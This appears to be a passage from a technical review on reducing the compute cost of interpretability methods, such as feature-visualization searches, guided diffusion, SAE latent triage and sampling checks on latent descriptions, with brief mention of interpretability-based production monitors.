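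In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic has moved from trying to explain whole networks towards safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic uses such translations in some of its production monitors. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A fast translation can therefore flag activity for investigation, but relying on it still requires independent evidence.

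### Making each search shorter

Starting a search from a better input, such as a prompt that ADAPT finds by beam search, can reduce the number of steps and restarts. Texts written from SAEExplainer's descriptions might also be good starting points, since some activate a latent more strongly than the best recorded example. However, searches that start from a known form of a concept are less likely to find an unknown form. Also running a few searches from random inputs would reduce this risk, but would add back some of the computation saved.

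Using fewer layers can also save time in methods that match the activations of real images, but only if the omitted layers account for much of the work. VITAL produced good pictures when it matched only the first and last of ResNet-50's four main blocks. The first block has the most positions to sort, with 256 channels of 56 by 56, and accounts for about 61% of the sorting across all four blocks, according to the earlier formula for VITAL's computational cost. Leaving out the two middle blocks saves only about 35% of the sorting, and the network must still run through to the last block. The search also no longer checks patterns of intermediate size, such as repeated eyes or paws.

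Diffusion models can save more by taking fewer steps. *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues, 2023) showed this with models that predict the activity of neurons in V4, a visual area of the monkey brain. Its method guides each denoising step in much the same way as EnergyDPS.

Gradient ascent took 1,000 steps and 219 seconds per image. Guided diffusion took 50 or 100 steps, depending on the neuron model, and 46 seconds on average, about 4.7 times as fast. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues estimate that guided diffusion would have cut the computing time for an earlier study from 1.25 GPU-years to 0.25.

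The saving in computation did not reduce activation. For one type of neuron model, guided diffusion produced an average response of 10.6, compared with 7.6 for gradient ascent. For the other, the difference was not significant. The diffusion images also produced stronger responses in a type of model not used in the search, which suggests that they relied less on the quirks of one network. However, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues did not show these images to monkeys, and they acknowledge that a prior can hide a model's biases.

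EnergyDPS, by contrast, took twice as long as MACO. A simple comparison explains how guided diffusion can be faster in one study and slower in the other. Let m be the time for a forward and backward pass through the model being studied, and g the extra time for the diffusion model at each step. Gradient ascent with G steps takes G · m, and guided diffusion with D steps takes D · (m + g). Guided diffusion is faster if:

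G / D > 1 + g / m

In the 2023 study, G/D was between 10 and 20, and the measured times imply that a guided step took about two to four times as long as a gradient step. The neuron models ran in groups of five, which probably made m larger relative to g. Zhou and colleagues attribute EnergyDPS's long computing time to its many denoising steps. If EnergyDPS takes as many steps as MACO, G/D is 1, and guided diffusion cannot be faster however small g is. The comparison also depends on the baseline, because MACO's 1,000 steps took only 48 seconds on a faster GPU.

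If EnergyDPS could produce equally good images with a tenth of the steps, it would take about 10 seconds per image instead of 96. Zhou and colleagues suggest samplers with fewer steps, or distillation, which trains a new diffusion model to do the work of several steps at once. Distillation requires extra training and adds another opaque network. With fewer steps, the guidance also corrects the image fewer times, so the samples might activate the unit less or be less natural. Researchers can measure activation and naturalness before using the faster version.

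### Searching only where it matters

Triage means using a method that needs little compute on every unit and running the search only on those that matter. For the 425,984 latents of the Gemma 2 2B autoencoders, a corpus pass for all of them and a search for 1% would take about 100 GPU-hours in total, compared with about 9,500 for searching every latent.

The researcher still has to choose the 1%. Latents that contribute strongly to a behaviour under investigation are an obvious choice. Another is latents whose descriptions fail a simple test, such as the activation test that He and colleagues used. They also compared the average activation on five texts that should activate a latent with the average on five that should not. The first average was higher for 77% of SAEExplainer's descriptions of latents in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Running an 80-second search for each of the other 23% would take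 about 83 GPU-hours, instead of 364 for all 16,384 latents in that layer, not counting the test. He and colleagues did not try triage, so this only illustrates the possible reduction in computing time.

A misleading description can pass such a test. The ContextBench latent that responds more strongly to famous people from the past also activates on texts about recent celebrities. With triage, a description that mentions only recent celebrities would therefore be accepted, and the search that could correct it would never run.

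Running the search on a random sample of the accepted latents gives an estimate of how often their descriptions are misleading. A sample of 300 takes under 7 GPU-hours at 80 seconds per latent. If the search finds no mistakes in that sample, the rate of mistakes it can detect is below 1% with 95% confidence. The sample cannot reveal mistakes that the search misses, and a rate of 1% would still leave thousands of misleading descriptions among 400,000 latents.

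The same approach works for single predictions. On Samek and colleagues' hardware, running LRP on a million images and Meaningful Perturbation on 1% of them would take about five and a half hours, compared with 17 days for Meaningful Perturbation on all of them. If the selection includes only images with odd-looking heatmaps, it will miss cases where LRP gives a plausible but wrong explanation. Such errors are easier to find if the selection also includes some random images and every image where a mistake would have serious consequences.
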